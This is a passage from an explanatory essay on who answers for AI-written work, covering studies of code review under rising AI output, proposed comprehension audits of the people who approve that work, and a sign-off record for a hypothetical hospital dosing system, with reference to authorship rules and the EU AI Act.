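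As a remedy, Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla propose a model of the collaboration itself. Scientists already need a model of how an experiment produces its data before they can interpret the results. A social model would describe who makes which decisions, what interests and values they have, and how these affect the methods and findings. It would include conflicts of interest, since the philosophers do not think anyone can remove them all. For the dosing system, it might include the facts that the pump's manufacturer paid for the flow tests and that the ward manager wants to launch before winter.

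Freedman accepts that large groups have this problem but denies that it undermines what individuals believe. She holds that the evidence a person needs depends on how much the matter means to that person. In her example, a tennis fan overhears a stranger say that Roger Federer has lost a match and phones her partner, who confirms it. The fan's belief is justified even if the stranger was careless and her partner was joking. A nurse who confirms a dose with the pharmacy could be justified in the same way, but this would not protect the patient if the dose were wrong.

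Palermos (2022) argues in *Responsibility in epistemic collaborations* that a group can itself be responsible for what it concludes. People who work closely together notice when something goes wrong, as when a mathematician spots weak data from an experimenter and alerts a colleague. If nobody raises a doubt as the work proceeds, the group is responsible by default, even if no member fully understands how it reached its answer. Individuals may still answer for errors that others can trace to them, but their individual responsibility never adds up to the group's. Palermos also considers an alternative view that individuals are answerable for breaking their commitments to one another.

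This account relies on constant contact between members. Specialists who each receive a few rows of a claim table and send back their verdicts have little chance to notice one another's mistakes, so their silence is much weaker evidence. Commitments are more useful to the hospital. If the device engineer promised to test the pump with the software's real commands and didn't, she must answer for that, whether or not anyone can show the test would have prevented an accident.

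### Parts that no person made

In a medical trial, a person made each judgement call, even if the call is hard to find. When an AI system writes a hospital's dosing software, the AI makes decisions such as how to treat a missing blood test or an implausible weight, so nobody at the hospital remembers making them.

Some software developers already submit AI-written code they can't explain. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and surveyed 2,590. Of those asked to compare their work with the time before AI wrote code, 49% said that code authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change, and 26% said less often. One developer had asked authors why they did something a certain way and been told, "AI just did this and I left it like that." Bodkin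 and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which using AI left developers with a poorer understanding of a programming library they were learning and saved them no significant time on average.

An expert who signs an AI system's report is much like a doctor who puts her name to a ghostwritten paper. *Responsibility is not required for authorship* cites Kukla's observation that ghostwriters sometimes seem at least as well placed to take responsibility for a paper as its official authors. But a human ghostwriter can be questioned and blamed. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* lists three conditions for responsibility: control over the outcome, a duty concerning it, and the capacity to be held responsible. The AI system may have had the most control, but no court or employer can hold it to account. The expert meets the other two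 conditions, but she has real control only if she understands the work well enough to know when to refuse to sign.

### More work than people can read

Understanding AI output takes time, and the output is growing faster than the time people have to review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it takes effect. The company reached the target ten months later.

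The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The percentages understate the change. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026 there were 310, of which about 99 (32%) had none. Unreviewed code therefore grew much faster than the company's output. People commented on more pull requests than before (about 65 instead of 39), but they couldn't keep up with the increase.

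He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss defects nobody has noticed and cannot show whether anyone understands the code.

After adjusting for size, AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval than other changes by the same author in the same month. The reason is less clear. He and colleagues found no increase in rounds of revision, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code.

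Using AI to review work does not necessarily free people's time. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after software projects adopted an AI reviewer, their maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and 14% more comments on each. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, the typical respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. Keeping up had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%. Respondents who used AI to review had slightly more difficulty than those who didn't, perhaps because people with heavy loads are more likely to use it. Most respondents still thought AI had made their reviews better and faster. Only 9% of those invited took part, so the survey may overrepresent people with strong opinions.

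Bodkin and colleagues looked for the same strain in public AI projects, comparing early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026 across 2,135 code repositories belonging to 224 organisations. For accepted changes that a person had reviewed, they measured how many comments reviewers made on particular lines per thousand lines added or deleted. The rate was 3.96 in early 2024. By June 2026 it had fallen to 1.44 for changes with detectable AI use and 1.82 for the rest.

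This fall came mostly from changes getting longer. The published totals imply that the average reviewed change without detectable AI use grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while comments per change fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. Changes with detectable AI use averaged about 770 lines and also received about 1.1 comments.

A comment count is only a rough measure of attention. A reviewer can study a change closely and have nothing to say, and some of the extra lines were probably generated files that nobody needs to read. AI use often leaves no trace in the records, so the two groups can't be cleanly separated. Public projects may also differ from the private work of leading AI companies.

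### Examining the people who approved the work

An outsider can test whether anyone understands what a team has approved, even if reading all of it is impossible. Bodkin and colleagues proposed such tests, called comprehension audits, in October 2026, mainly for companies that use AI to develop more AI. Auditors question the people responsible for the product instead of inspecting the product itself.

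The auditors work inside the company for months and choose contributions to study, such as an experiment or a new part of a system. Each may consist of hundreds of code changes. The auditors can pick a contribution because it is important or looks poorly reviewed, but they should choose some at random. They study each one without telling the team, prepare questions and then call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to learn the answers.

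The meeting resembles the oral examination for a doctorate and might last 90 minutes. Team members may use AI to find and display a file, but not to analyse it or answer for them. The auditors want to know what the team understood when it approved the work, so anyone who has learned an answer since then must say so. How much the team has to know depends on the subject:

| Depth required | What it covers | A question about the dosing software |
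|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the code behaves, how the team made its decisions | What does the software do if a blood test is missing? |
| Familiarity | Main findings and the analysis of results | For which patients were the predictions worst? |
| Limited | The inner workings of AI models | Why did the AI system prefer this formula? |

No single person has to know all this. For each important aspect, at least one member of the team must be able to answer.

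An invented case in the proposal shows how a team might fail an audit. AI has written about 70% of a program that runs experiments and passes the best model on to other teams. People have reviewed every change. The team leader explains the design well and tells the auditor that the program ignores any experiment that stops early. When the auditor asks to see the code that does this, a colleague finds that the program actually fills in the missing scores with typical ones, so it could choose a model from an unfinished experiment. Nobody knows whether this has happened, and the team fails.

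After a failure, the company must pause release of everything that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, until the team can show that it understands the work. After repeated failures, a department can lose its authority to release anything and be forced to withdraw earlier versions. The team can appeal. The company may not punish individuals for their answers, which should make people more willing to admit what they don't know.

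Passing does not mean the work is right. In a second invented case, an engineer repeats a test after getting a strange result, reports only the second run and admits he cannot justify leaving out the first. He passes, with advice to be more rigorous, because he understands what he did. A hospital would therefore need audits as well as its other checks.

No company has yet tried the full procedure. For a first trial, Bodkin and colleagues suggest about 22 audits over three months, which would take roughly 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 of the company's. Together, that is about 52 hours per audit, not counting the auditors' training.

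### What a random sample can find

At that price, a company can examine only a small part of its work. Suppose its staff do not understand 5% of the contributions they have approved. If auditors examine 20 at random, the chance that they find at least one of these is

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64%.

So even with a problem this common, all 20 audits would find nothing wrong about a third of the time. If the share were 1%, the 20 audits would find a case only 18% of the time. Random audits are much better at detecting a general collapse in understanding. At a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits would find at least one case 99% of the time.

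Auditing a small random sample will also miss most of the work that the company's staff do not understand. If they do not understand 20 of the 400 contributions the company approved, auditing 20 at random will find one of these on average and leave 19. When an audit finds a failure, the company should repair it and examine similar work.

Spreading audits across teams can make it much easier to catch failures that are concentrated in one team. Suppose 20 teams each made 20 of the 400 contributions, and one team understands none of its own. Auditing one contribution from every team is certain to expose the problem, whereas choosing 20 at random from the whole list would miss it about a third of the time. If each team instead has one contribution that it doesn't understand, auditing one per team has the same 64% chance of finding a failure as before, so spreading the audits does no harm here.

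The hospital's job is smaller because only 18 of its 60 claims need more than one specialty. If questions about each took ten minutes, an auditor could cover all 18 in three hours without sampling.

### Could a team pass without understanding the joins?

A team could satisfy the rule that somebody must be able to answer each question even though nobody understands how the dose and the pump work together. If the pump treats a dose per kilogram as a total dose, the pharmacologist and the device engineer can still correctly explain the dose and the pump, respectively.

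The grading rules do cover how components interact, so an auditor could fail the team over this join, but only if she thought to ask about it. Bodkin and colleagues expect auditors to be as qualified as experts in the subject, which is reasonable when the subject is AI research. An auditor of the dosing system would need to know something about five fields, and she could miss the same join the team missed.

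The auditor could improve the examination by separately asking the people on each side of a handoff what a particular number means and comparing their answers. She could also have one team member trace a dose through the system, as a generalist would, and explain every handoff aloud. Neither exercise requires the auditor to know in advance where the fault is.

### A usable sign-off record

The sign-off is the recorded decision that people may use an output, and its value depends on how much the record contains. An approval with no explanation doesn't show a later reader whether the reviewer spent two days on the work or two minutes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled, while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month.

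For the dosing system, the record might include the following:

| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Exact version | Dosing software 1.3, with a checksum for each file, and the pump's model and software version |
| Who checked each claim, and how | Claim 7: a named pharmacologist calculated 20 doses by hand before seeing the software's |
| What nobody checked | Claim 44, that the formula works for patients on dialysis, because no kidney specialist was available |
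| Resulting limits | The software refuses patients on dialysis |
| Dissent | A nurse expects staff to enter estimated weights on busy nights |
| Interests | The pump's manufacturer paid for the flow tests |
| Decision | The chief pharmacist approves use on two wards and can stop it at any time |
| Conditions for reopening | Any change to the software or pump, three patients in a month with drug levels more than 30% from the prediction, or six months of use |

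The unchecked claims are probably the most important entry in the record. Someone who sees 59 approved claims may assume that the last one is a formality, so the record should include the practical consequences of the gap. Here the hospital can avoid the problem by not using the software for patients on dialysis. If an unchecked claim affected every patient, the hospital would have to find a specialist or delay the launch.

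People who dissent should give their reasons. A physicist who takes her name off a paper shows that she objects, but readers may never learn why. If the nurse's objection is on record and a patient later receives a wrong dose, investigators will know to check the weights first. The entry on interests is a small version of the model that Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla wanted. It should also record each judgement call, such as accepting a formula that is sometimes wrong by 20%, along with who made it and which mistake that person was more worried about.

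Conditions for reopening are most effective when the hospital sets them before launch. After a few months of relying on the software, staff may find reasons to explain away a bad result. A threshold agreed in advance, such as three patients in a month, makes that harder, though the hospital should still investigate a single serious injury at once.

Naming people may also make them more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. But naming someone who cannot understand or stop a system only provides a person to blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone. The chief pharmacist should therefore have the power to refuse, and enough time to use it.

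### Authorship rules and the law

The chief pharmacist cannot vouch for every claim, and scientific journals have had the same problem. Some have asked for a guarantor, one researcher who takes full responsibility for a paper. *Responsibility for scientific misconduct in collaborative papers* examines whether anyone can take that responsibility if nobody took part in all the work.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors asks authors to be accountable for ensuring that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part of the work are properly investigated and resolved. *Responsibility is not required for authorship* argues that if authors must be able to answer such questions themselves, often nobody qualifies as an author, and that if they only have to be able to arrange an investigation, the rule demands too little. *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science*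 recommends that all authors answer for their own contributions, and that at least some make sure questions about any part of the work are investigated and the outcome is documented.

That division suits a sign-off better than authorship. *What's the point of authors?* distinguishes five functions of naming authors, including giving credit and supporting accountability. Someone who only organised the checking may not deserve credit for a discovery, but a sign-off gives no credit. The specialists can answer for their claims, and the chief pharmacist can answer for whether the right people checked them, whether anyone checked how they fit together, and whether it was reasonable to go ahead despite the gaps.

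The law may soon require some understanding too. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and cannot do, and override or stop them. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the article does not specify clearly how much those people must understand. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed this and the other rules for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The later date would probably apply to software that sets patients' doses.

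Article 14 concerns people who supervise a system in use, such as a nurse who sees a strange dose and stops the pump. Dosing software with clear warnings and a stop button might satisfy it even if no pharmacologist had checked claim 52. Other parts of the Act and the rules for medical devices require more evidence of safety. A nurse at a bedside has only seconds to judge a dose, so she depends on the people who had months to check the system. Her hospital can use the sign-off record to see what they did in that time.
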